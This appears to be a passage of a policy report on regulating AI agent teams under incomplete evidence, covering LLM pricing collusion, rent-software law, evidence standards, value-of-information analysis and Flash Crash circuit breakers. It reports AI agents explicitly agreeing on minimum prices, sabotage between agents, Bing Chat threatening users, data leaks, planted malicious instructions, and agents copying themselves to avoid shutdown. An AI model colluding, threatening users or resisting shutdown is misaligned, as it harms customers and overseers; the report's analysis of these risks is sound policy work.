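Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. When products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer, standard learning programs usually end up at the competitive price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents built like those of Fish and colleagues could keep prices high even in such markets, though this depended on how sellers deployed them and which rivals they faced.

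Anthropic's pricing game seems to conflict with the result for five sellers. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

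The two conditions support different claims. The messages in the private channel record an explicit agreement, which would be illegal price-fixing if managers made it. Identical prices on a public list are harder to interpret, because sellers with the same costs and similar products also charge the same price when they compete. If the wholesale price is $10, eight agents that all charge $10.01 are competing hard, while eight that all charge $15 may not be. Anthropic's report gives neither a competitive benchmark for its game nor the number of runs, so it cannot show whether large groups collude without a private channel.

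### Telling collusion from ordinary price-matching

Researchers can separate the two with three tests, each of which changes one thing:

| Test | Ordinary competition | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the price with the competitive benchmark | Close to it | Clearly above it |
| Force one seller to cut its price | The cut would not pay even if rivals did nothing | The cut would pay if rivals did nothing, but their response makes it a loss |
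| Hide rivals' past prices from every seller | The price barely changes | The price falls |

The second test needs two versions, one in which the rivals respond freely and one in which the experimenter holds their prices fixed. In the café example, A would earn an extra $10 a day by cutting its price to $4 if B stayed at $5, so only B's reaction can explain why A does not. Without the fixed version, a researcher could blame the rivals' reaction for making a price cut unprofitable when the cut would have lost money anyway.

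Raising every seller's costs would be less informative, since prices would rise together in both cases. Finding that sellers match one another's price cuts is also inconclusive, because matching can itself be the punishment. If B copies A's $4 price the next day, A loses the same $20 a day as it would in a deliberate price war.

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely force a price cut, but they can look for accidental ones, such as a data error that lowers a station's price for an hour, and record whether rivals follow and when prices recover. None of these tests shows that sellers agreed on anything. Two cafés that show every sign of tacit collusion in these tests may never have communicated, and courts usually look for communication.

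### From reports to lawsuits and statutes

Official advisers at first asked for more evidence. According to Clark and Ershov, Germany's Monopolies Commission said in 2018 that further monitoring was needed before any change in the law. In 2019 a British expert panel said that a new legal approach might become necessary if more evidence emerged that algorithms were coordinating on their own.

The cases that changed the law concerned competitors' use of shared pricing software. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords used the software to coordinate higher rents. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents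 to all of them. The complaint drew on contracts, company statements and the design of the software, and did not depend on showing that separate programs had learned to collude.

In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent. The company would be allowed to train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

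California's Assembly Bill 325, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. New York's law on rent-setting algorithms, also signed in October 2025, took effect that December. It covers software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations breaks the law.

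| Measure | Landlords who pool data through one vendor | Sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Restricts the data that the software may use | Does not address them |
| California's AB 325 | Illegal if there is an agreement or coercion | Not illegal without an agreement or coercion |
| New York's law | Illegal for residential rents | Not the conduct that the law describes |

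Under California's definition, two shops that both use GPT-4 and give it each other's prices, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, arguably use a common pricing algorithm. But if the shops never agreed to restrain trade and nobody coerced them, they have not broken the new provisions, even if their customers pay close to the monopoly price.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This matters for AI agents because a secret agreement and independent learning can produce the same prices. More such cases may now reach the stage where plaintiffs can obtain a company's prompts and logs, but they must still prove an agreement or coercion to win.

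The Department of Justice has discussed autonomous agents more directly in speeches. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior official's warning in 2025 about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, who helps lead the department's criminal antitrust work. He said in 2026 that a company does not have a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. He added, "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad's position holds the company responsible, but it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

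Companies may find Glad's standard hard to meet. GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in experiments by Fish and colleagues, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no. A company has to test its agent against other sellers' agents to learn how it will behave.

### What the laws take for granted

Researchers have tested the early steps of the argument well. Repeated competition can make high prices stable, and simple programs can learn to sustain them with punishments. Several experiments show that language models can reach high prices quickly in small simulated markets. The evidence from real markets comes mainly from one study of one product in one country. That study concerns software from 2017, not language models, and cannot show whether separate programs learned to collude or a shared vendor coordinated them.

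American law mostly avoids that last question by targeting shared software, where there is a vendor to sue and there may be contracts to read. This is a reasonable place to begin, but the experiments on autonomous learning do not directly support it. Calvano and colleagues, whom a legislator might cite in defence of New York's law, tested programs that shared neither data nor a vendor.

The RealPage settlement is also based on the assumption that removing confidential data will make landlords compete harder. Keppo and colleagues say their results support the theory behind the case, because prices were only 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data than the other. But the settlement restricts data for all of RealPage's customers, so it does not create that inequality between them. The agents in the experiment also lacked a rival's past prices, which many real sellers can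 look up. Petrol prices in Germany were public, so a ban on confidential data would not have stopped stations from monitoring one another.

Researchers could use New York's law to test the assumption by comparing rents in buildings whose landlords used the software before December 2025 with rents in similar buildings whose landlords did not. If rents rose by 1% over the next year in the first group and by 3% in the second, the law may have kept rents in the affected buildings about 2% lower than they would otherwise have been. The comparison is fair only if rents in the two groups had been rising at the same pace before the law. It would understate the benefit if the other landlords had been following the software users' rents and raised their own more slowly after the law.

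## How much evidence a rule should wait for

New York restricted rent-setting software before anyone knew whether the restriction would lower rents. That may have been sensible. Tenants may keep overpaying while legislators wait for better evidence, but legislators who act early may ban something harmless or miss the real cause. People who work on AI policy debate this trade-off for AI in general, usually under the name "evidence-based AI policy".

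### The case for a high standard

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote several people who want strong evidence before new rules, but mostly disagree with them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, because they saw little scientific evidence of the catastrophic harms it addressed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by seventeen researchers, asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal".

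For agent teams, the marginal risk is the harm a team adds to what one agent, or the present payroll program, would do anyway.

Rules based on weak findings can cost a lot and achieve nothing. In the first version of Kim and colleagues' study, errors did the most damage in tasks with many tools, but this effect disappeared in a later version. If a regulator had relied on the first version and required a person to check every handoff between agents in such tasks, companies would have had to pay for those checks.

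A rule can also fix the wrong problem. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the coders did harm even though they couldn't message one another, and a group chat nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents for Mythos Preview. Someone who reads that teams behave worse than single agents might want to ban messaging between agents, but in this task a ban would have left the harm in place and removed something that helped.

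Bad rules also tend to last. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep a rule that holds back new competitors, and an official who repeals it risks being blamed for the next incident. A rule written in response to sabotage between Opus 4.6 agents could remain in force after every model that behaves that way has been retired.

These arguments are strongest against bans and compulsory designs, and weaker against a duty to report incidents, which usually costs less and does not depend on any theory of why teams fail. They also leave out the harm of having no rule, which falls on people such as the employee whose medical details leak.

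### How a high standard can mislead

Casper and colleagues object to waiting for evidence when the supply of it is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on the decisions that led to this. Researchers also study what they can measure easily and what they already value. Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that values related to performance far outnumbered user rights and ethical principles.

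Research on agent teams is skewed in the same way. Dozens of studies measure accuracy on a benchmark because that is easy to do, but nobody can experiment with thousands of agents on a real bank's payment system. If officials demand the same kind of proof for every claim, they will be able to act on wasted money long before they can act on a payment failure.

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues treat this as a warning against trusting a good record, but it supports a slightly different conclusion. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). The mistake was to treat that evidence as strong, and applying a high standard to claims of safety as well as claims of harm would have helped.

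They argue from history that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", which sounds much like the 2024 letter on SB 1047. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had company ties that the article did not disclose.

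When a company benefits from calling the evidence weak, there is good reason to check whether someone has left out unfavourable studies. But the evidence may still be weak, so the company's interest is not enough to dismiss the argument. The list of historical cases contains only delays that turned out badly, so it can't show how often a call for more evidence is a mistake. Estimating that would also require cases where concerns faded on closer study.

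Casper and colleagues' complaint about vagueness is more useful. The 2024 article sets milestones such as a taxonomy of risks, and they reply that a reasonable taxonomy already existed. An official who wants to wait should therefore name the result that would end the wait, such as messages raising leaks by 10 points in a test with 200 runs per arm. Without a named result, the need for more research can justify waiting forever.

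Casper and colleagues propose that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more. They argue that postponing a transparency rule for lack of evidence is self-defeating, since the rule would supply that evidence.

### A middle position from California

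In the same month as his veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues take no side on any particular bill, and respond to the dispute by broadening what counts as evidence. The science of testing AI is too young for them to insist on randomised trials, as medicine often can, so they also accept modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to make systems fail. They recommend rules that generate evidence, including public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

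The camps overlap. Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 article in favor of a high standard, and all three leaders of the California project co-wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* with him for the journal *Science* in 2025. Much of the remaining disagreement is about bans and other burdensome measures.

Broadening the definition is also risky, because Emergence AI's simulated towns would then count as evidence, and an official could cite the collapse of the Grok town to support almost any restriction. A single simulated collapse may justify funding a better experiment, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

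### Who has to prove what

Take the claim that office agents from different companies leak more private data when they can exchange free text. One possible rule would ban free text and make the agents use fixed forms. Another would make companies count runs and leaks, and save the logs from a random sample of runs.

The ban does not meet a high standard of evidence. None of the experiments described earlier compares these two arrangements between real companies, and fixed forms might prevent one agent from questioning another's mistake. Casper and colleagues could reply that waiting will not help, because the data are in company logs. But that reply supports the counting rule, not the ban. The counting rule also carries a risk, since saving messages puts the medical details in one more place they can leak from.

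When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a company's agents leak in 15% of 200 runs with free text and 10% of 200 runs with forms, a difference of 5 points with an interval from -1.5 to 11.5. A regulator who must prove that free text increases leaks would fail, and the agents would stay in use. But if the company must prove that any increase is below 5 points, it would fail with the same data and have to switch to forms.

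A sensible rule puts the burden of proof on whoever can produce the evidence most easily. For a company's own team of agents, that is the company, which has the prompts, logs and model. The amount of proof required should also depend on the harm. Showing that a leak occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without one. Requiring that many may be reasonable for a hospital, but it would stop a small firm from letting agents book meeting rooms.

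This doesn't work between companies, because no company can run its competitors' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian report of August 2026, calls this the joint evaluation gap. A marketplace operator could close the gap by requiring participants to test their agents together in a shared environment, so it is better to put the burden on the operator than on any one seller. The open internet has no operator, so a public body would probably have to pay for the tests there. Nobody can prove that an agent is safe with every other agent it might interact with, so a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban.

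### How evidence reaches officials

Governments commission some of the evidence they use. Australia's industry department paid the Gradient Institute for both of the institute's reports on agent teams. A report's scope determines what officials hear about, and the first of these reports, in 2025, left out agents with different owners. California's project shows one way to guard against a narrow view. Its leaders published a draft in March 2025, named 24 outside reviewers with very different opinions about AI, and invited wider comment before the final version in June.

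The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, is an expert panel's summary of research for governments. According to the Australian report, the 2026 edition finds that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add further risks. This gives an official reason to take the concern seriously, but the official still needs an estimate of how large the risks are.

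Standards bodies turn research into requirements, sometimes before anyone has tested whether the requirements work. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires companies to record the full chain of agents' actions. Such a standard can become nearly compulsory if large customers insist on it.

Anyone can respond to a consultation. In the United States, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it decides, but it does not have to follow them. Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time.

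### Who cites what in American consultations

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied the evidence in comments submitted to federal consultations. The researchers found 40 consultations, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These drew 13,698 comments. Removing 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, as well as duplicates and attachments such as news articles, left 2,664.

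A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations. In a test against documents that people had marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type. The researchers then compared groups of commenters, allowing for the length of each comment and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that a business cited:

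| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

(Chance could explain the trade associations' figure for research and the legal figures for universities and government bodies.)

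A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Tran and colleagues say this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which may be a delaying tactic. The citation counts do not establish that, because the study did not record what each commenter wanted or which companies had made such calls. "Website" is also a broad category that can include a company's own technical reports. A company that submitted its unpublished leak rates, with the number of runs, would give officials evidence they lack without citing anything.

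Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study accounted for 55% of it. In Tran and colleagues' table, 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the paper's statement that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64% of their self-citations.

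Preprints made up 42% of all research citations, and the share did not differ reliably between groups. An official therefore has to look for later versions of each preprint and count it only once, even if ten comments cite it.

### Australia's report on agents from different organisations

The Australian report sorts deployments by how much governance the agents have in common. One organisation may control them all, several may accept shared rules, as in a marketplace, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. For each risk it lists possible controls and who could apply them, but it makes no policy recommendations. The support for the risks that cross organisational boundaries varies widely:

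| Risk | Main support |
|---|---|
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Simulations of fisheries, pastures and pollution |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Simulated markets, and a study of older software at German petrol stations |
| Agents bargain deceptively | Simulated trading |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Experiments, and attempted attacks on a live network |
| An outsider lures an agent onto an unapproved channel | One security demonstration |
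| Companies' agents misunderstand each other | Mainly reasoning |
| Agents agree deals that nobody authorised | Mainly reasoning, with an invented example |
| Many agents act alike and destabilise a market | Mainly reasoning, with the 2010 Flash Crash as an analogy |
| Agents copy themselves and avoid shutdown | Mainly reasoning |

Even the upper rows give no rates of harm. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions. That count doesn't measure how many agents were infected, and one account made 60 of the posts. The report also presents the German petrol prices as a documented case of tacit collusion, although a shared software vendor could explain them.

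For some of the lower rows, the lack of experiments may only mean that nobody has run them. In the report's example, two companies' agents both use a field called "deadline" but define it differently. A researcher could test this in a few days by having two agents process 200 orders with agreed definitions and 200 without, then counting late deliveries. A market crash is much harder to test, because the result depends on how many agents there are and how similar they are. Regulators can reasonably expect an experiment before they regulate the wording of order forms, but if they wait for one on market crashes, a real crash may happen first.

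The remedies need evidence too. The report describes its controls as workable "in principle". One control against collusion is to make agents exchange structured data instead of free text. That removes a channel for explicit agreements, but sellers' agents can still watch one another's prices.

The Gradient researchers also asked companies what they were using in mid-2026. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare, and agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. Because so few such systems are in use, a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of how safe they would be in large numbers, but officials may still have time to set up joint tests and incident reporting before companies depend on them.

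### Article 73 and incidents with more than one cause

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. The European Commission consulted the public on draft guidelines for these reports. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the draft for assuming that each incident is a single event caused by a single system. They want the guidelines to cover harm that arises between systems or builds up over many small events. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have a way to report incidents, which the draft did not provide.

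Suppose a company's human-resources agent sends a new employee's file to a supplier's agent, which includes a medical detail from the file in its instructions to a courier. The first agent is allowed to share the file, and the second is allowed to write to the courier. If the guidelines only cover failures of a company's own system, both companies can truthfully say they had none, and nobody reports the leak. It would help if companies also reported which other systems were involved and used a shared reference number, so that two reports of one leak aren't mistaken for two leaks.

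Fernández Ashman and colleagues' examples are weaker than this argument. Besides the German petrol prices and the Flash Crash, they cite AI models that repeated propaganda planted by a Russian network, which need not involve any contact between agents. But regulators do not need proof that multi-agent incidents are common before they adopt a reporting rule, because the rule's purpose is to find out. If the reporting form has no place to record a second system, official statistics will show few multi-agent incidents however many there are.

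Their criticism applies to the draft guidelines, which they expected to become binding in August 2026. In July, however, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Before repeating the criticism, an official or company should check whether the final guidelines still assume a single cause and when the reporting duty takes effect for the system in question.

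## Choosing a policy measure when the evidence is incomplete

Health services often have to decide whether to fund a new treatment before the evidence is complete. They have a method for this, called value-of-information analysis, which officials can also apply to rules for agent teams. The value of information is how much doing a study first would reduce the expected loss from a decision.

The procedure has four steps:

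1. List the options, including doing nothing.
2. Estimate the loss from each option if the claim of harm is true, and if it is false.
3. Find the probability of harm at which the best option changes.
4. Ask whether a study could move the estimated probability past that point, and whether it would finish in time.

### A worked illustration

A regulator is considering a rule that office agents from different companies must exchange fixed forms instead of free text. The numbers in this example are invented. If free text causes leaks, the leaks will cost $100 million over five years. The rule would prevent all of them and cost companies $20 million over the same period. The regulator puts the probability that free text causes leaks at 0.3.

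| | Claim true (0.3) | Claim false (0.7) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The regulator should act, and would be right to do so at any probability above

$$p^{*} = \frac{\text{cost of the rule}}{\text{harm it prevents}} = \frac{20}{100} = 0.2$$

The harm in this formula includes only what the rule would prevent. If fixed forms stopped half the leaks, the threshold would be 20/50, or 0.4. A probability of 0.3 would fall below it, so the regulator should not restrict free text. Evidence that a remedy works can therefore matter as much as evidence of harm.

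With perfect information, the regulator would introduce the rule only if the claim were true. The expected loss would fall from 20 to 0.3 × 20 = 6, so perfect information is worth 14, and no study can be worth more. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) recommends stopping the analysis at this point if research would cost more than perfect information is worth.

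Real studies can give wrong results. This one would find harm 80% of the time if the claim is true (its sensitivity) and no harm 90% of the time if the claim is false (its specificity).

| Result | Probability | Chance that the claim is true | Best choice | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm found | 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31 | 77% | Rule | 0.31 × 20 = 6.2 |
| No harm found | 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.69 | 9% | No rule | 0.06 × 100 = 6.0 |

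The expected loss is now 12.2, so the study is worth 20 − 12.2 = 7.8, minus whatever it costs to run.

The study has value only because its result could change the decision. For any starting probability *p*, the expected loss with the study is

$$20\,[0.8p + 0.1(1-p)] + 100 \times 0.2p = 2 + 34p$$

This is lower than the loss from doing nothing (100*p*) when *p* is above 3%, and lower than the loss from the rule (20) when *p* is below 53%. Outside that range the regulator should decide without the study. If the study costs 3, the range narrows to between 8% and 44%. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) introduced this pair of thresholds for doctors choosing between leaving a patient alone, ordering a test and starting treatment at once.

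A regulator should ask for the measured difference in leaks, not just a yes or no, since 4 points and 18 points may call for different decisions. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests also give a graded result, and that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test.

The most uncertain number is not always the one to study. If the leaks could cost from 80 to 300, the expected loss without a rule would be between 24 and 90. That whole range is above 20, so research on the cost of leaks could not change the decision.

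### What waiting costs

The study is worth 7.8 only if its result arrives immediately. Spread evenly over five years, the expected loss without a rule is 6 a year, compared with 4 a year for the rule, so each year of waiting costs an extra 2. Each year also uses up time in which the result would have been useful, which is worth 7.8/5 = 1.56. Waiting *d* years for the study therefore gains

$$7.8 - (2 + 1.56)\,d$$

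compared with introducing the rule now and keeping it. The gain disappears after about 2.2 years.

For AI agents the limit may be much shorter, because findings go out of date. If companies replace their models after two years, a study that takes one year can guide only one year of policy. The study would gain 1.56 but waiting for it would lose 2, so the regulator should not wait. Fenwick and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on how long analysts assume a decision will stay relevant, and that published analyses often assume 10 to 20 years without a clear justification.

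The regulator can also introduce the rule and run the study at the same time. Whether this is better depends on how much of the cost companies could recover if the regulator repealed the rule. The table shows the expected loss for a one-year study whose findings last the full five years:

| Choice | Rule costs 4 a year | Rule costs 10 at the start and 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the rule and keep it | 20 | 20 |
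| Wait for the study, then decide | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Introduce the rule during the study, then decide | 13.8 | 19.3 |

It is better to wait if companies must rebuild their software at the start. Health services face a similar choice when they fund a treatment either for everyone while research continues or only for patients in the research. Fenwick and colleagues say that funding it only for patients in the research may be more appropriate when adoption requires spending that nobody can recover, although other patients then go without. A rule for all companies can also prevent the study, because no company would still be using free text. The regulator would then have to exempt some companies or rely on laboratory research.

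### Where the calculation fails

No experiment on agent teams yields a number like 0.3, but the regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.2. If experts' estimates range from 0.25 to 0.6, they all support the rule. If they range from 0.05 to 0.5, the calculation doesn't determine whether to adopt it. One alternative is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret is 20 for an unnecessary rule and 80 for a missing one, so the regulator would adopt the rule. But this method ignores probability, so it would support a rule against any imagined disaster that was large enough.

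Expected losses alone are a poor guide when harm is irreversible. A 1% chance of losing 2,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 20, but a business that can survive losing 20 may not survive losing 2,000. If many agents bring down a payment system, a better rule next year will not revive the companies that failed. An official can first make a political judgement about the highest acceptable probability of such an event, then use expected losses to choose among the options that stay within that limit.

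The totals also don't show which group bears each loss. In the illustration, the leaks harm employees and companies pay for the rule, so a regulator that adds up dollars lets one group's savings cancel the other's losses. If the regulator gives employees' losses twice the weight, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Officials will disagree about the weight, but they can state the one they use and show each group's losses separately.

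### Matching the measure to the evidence

Weaker measures need less certainty. Continuing the illustration, again with invented numbers:

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Best when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | Below 10% |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 10% | 10% to 12.5% |
| Required testing | 6 | 50% | 12.5% to 28% |
| Fixed forms | 20 | 100% | Above 28% |
| Ban on contact between companies' agents | 60 | 100% | Never |

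The ban is never the best choice because fixed forms prevent the same harm at a third of the cost. A supporter of a ban would have to identify harm that the cheaper measures leave in place. At the regulator's estimate of 30%, fixed forms result in a loss of 20 and testing in a loss of 21. Testing would also produce evidence about the claim, which could easily be worth more than the difference of 1.

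Real measures differ in all three respects that matter to an official:

| Measure | Evidence that justifies it | Cost if the claim is false | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and incident reporting | A plausible way for the harm to occur, or one incident | Staff time, storage and another copy of private data | Rates of harm, if companies also count uneventful runs |
| Required testing | A sound experiment that shows the harm in some team | The tests, and later release of safe products | Comparable results on current models |
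| Staged deployment | The same harm in several tests, or a harm that may appear only at scale | Later benefits for customers who have to wait | Effects in real use, with waiting customers as a comparison |
| Limits on particular uses | Evidence of harm in that use, and that the limit reduces it | The benefits of that use | A comparison with places that have no limit |
| Prohibition | Strong evidence of severe harm that weaker measures cannot prevent | All the benefits of the system | Very little, because only laboratories still run it |

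When a harm is hard to reverse, an official may reasonably choose a measure further down this table than the evidence alone supports. Staged deployment is often the best compromise, since the system stays small while its effects are uncertain. The stages have to increase the number of agents that can affect one another, as well as the number of customers. For example, a deployment to a thousand customers with three agents each would not have revealed what Flint and colleagues found in groups of a thousand agents.

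### Rules with a test built in

An official who has to act early can write the rule so that it produces the missing evidence, for example by first piloting it with some companies for a limited time. To test a rule requiring fixed forms instead of free text, the regulator could apply it to 40 of 80 companies, chosen at random, and compare leaks in the two halves after a year. But companies in the two halves would deal with one another, so a company using forms might still receive free text from a partner in the other half. The regulator should therefore assign whole groups of trading partners at random and count each group as one observation.

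A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so the rule's supporters have to make the case again. A review date only obliges somebody to reassess the rule, which stays in force if they do nothing. Sunset clauses suit rules about the behaviour of particular models. A rule against sabotage between Opus 4.6 agents would lapse unless newer models behaved the same way. An exemption for a model that passed a safety test should expire for the same reason. For severe harms a review date is safer, because a rule with a sunset clause can lapse just because the legislature was busy.

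A trigger is a test result, chosen before anyone has seen the data, that would lead the regulator to change the rule. For example, the regulator could promise to allow free text again if a test with 450 runs in each arm rules out an increase in leaks of more than 5 points. The regulator should also specify who will run the test, on which models, and what will happen if the result is unclear.

Triggers based on incident counts must allow for chance. If a network normally has one leak a month, a trigger of three leaks in a month would go off in about 63% of years even if nothing had changed. Raising the trigger to five reduces that to about 4%, but if leaks tripled, it would take more than five months on average to go off. Counting incidents also gives companies a reason not to look for them, so the regulator should plant leaks to test whether companies detect them.

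### Circuit breakers after the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, many American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the finding of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, that a mutual fund group had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund could have had a person manage the sale, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out, and a person might have slowed down as prices fell.

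High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the seller's formula, that much extra volume required about 2,400 more sales, even though the traders had taken almost none of the contracts off the market.

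The futures exchange's own safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the futures price steadied and began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling. Within 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading records from that day with those from the three days before. As prices fell, the high-frequency traders did not significantly change their pattern of buying and selling, but slower intermediaries did. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. A test of each program alone would probably have found nothing wrong, since the seller's program followed its formula and the high-frequency traders behaved as usual.

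This is good evidence that programs can do harm together while each works as intended, but it does not show how much of the harm came from their interaction. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without the high-frequency traders, and Kirilenko and colleagues describe one economic theory in which a large enough sale can crash a market simply because the usual buyers cannot take on more risk.

The stock market already had circuit breakers for halting trading in all shares at once, but the crash did not trigger them. On 10 June 2010, nearly four months before the regulators published their full report, the SEC approved new ones for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes. The rule was a pilot due to end on 10 December. The SEC could reasonably act before it knew the cause, because a short pause does little harm and is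 useful whichever program caused the crash, and the rule was easy to withdraw. In September the SEC extended the pilot to more shares and to exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares.

A second pilot, "limit up-limit down", replaced the first. Under it, nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band (Posner, *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*). The SEC approved the pilot in 2012 for one year, and it began in April 2013.

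The evaluations partly disagreed. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found fewer large, short-lived price swings than before individual shares had breakers, but whether they found an improvement from the first pilot to the second depended on their method. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found no fall in cancelled erroneous trades compared with the first pilot. Pauses became rarer in heavily traded shares and more common in the rest.

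These studies compared one period with another, so a calmer market could account for some of the improvement. The shares outside the pilots could not serve as a control group, because both pilots started with the most heavily traded shares. The results would have been much easier to interpret if the SEC had chosen the first shares at random.

The hardest test came on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that S&P 500 futures fell 5%, to their own limit, before the stock market opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that other safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half the shares that exchange-traded funds held. With those shares not trading, the funds' prices fell rapidly. The limits halted trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those halts involved just 327 exchange-traded products,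 about three each. One safeguard had caused another to misfire, an interaction effect that testing each one separately would have missed.

The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts after a pause. They had also corrected a fault in how they set the bands when a share opened without a trade. Pauses became less frequent after that correction. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) suggests that the fault could explain Moise and Flaherty's less favourable results.

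That order made the limits permanent, after six extensions of the pilot. The end dates kept the rule under review, but the rule ran for six years before a final decision. The exchanges had still not published an analysis of their latest changes, so the SEC relied on continued monitoring. The exchanges must publish quarterly statistics and an annual assessment, and report on major market events when the SEC asks. They must also check their forecast that traders would adapt to narrower bands at the start of the day. Past data suggested that these bands could raise the number of ordinary shares reaching a limit from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The SEC continued to scrutinize the rule after making it permanent, and rejected a further amendment in 2024.

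### A one-page evidence brief

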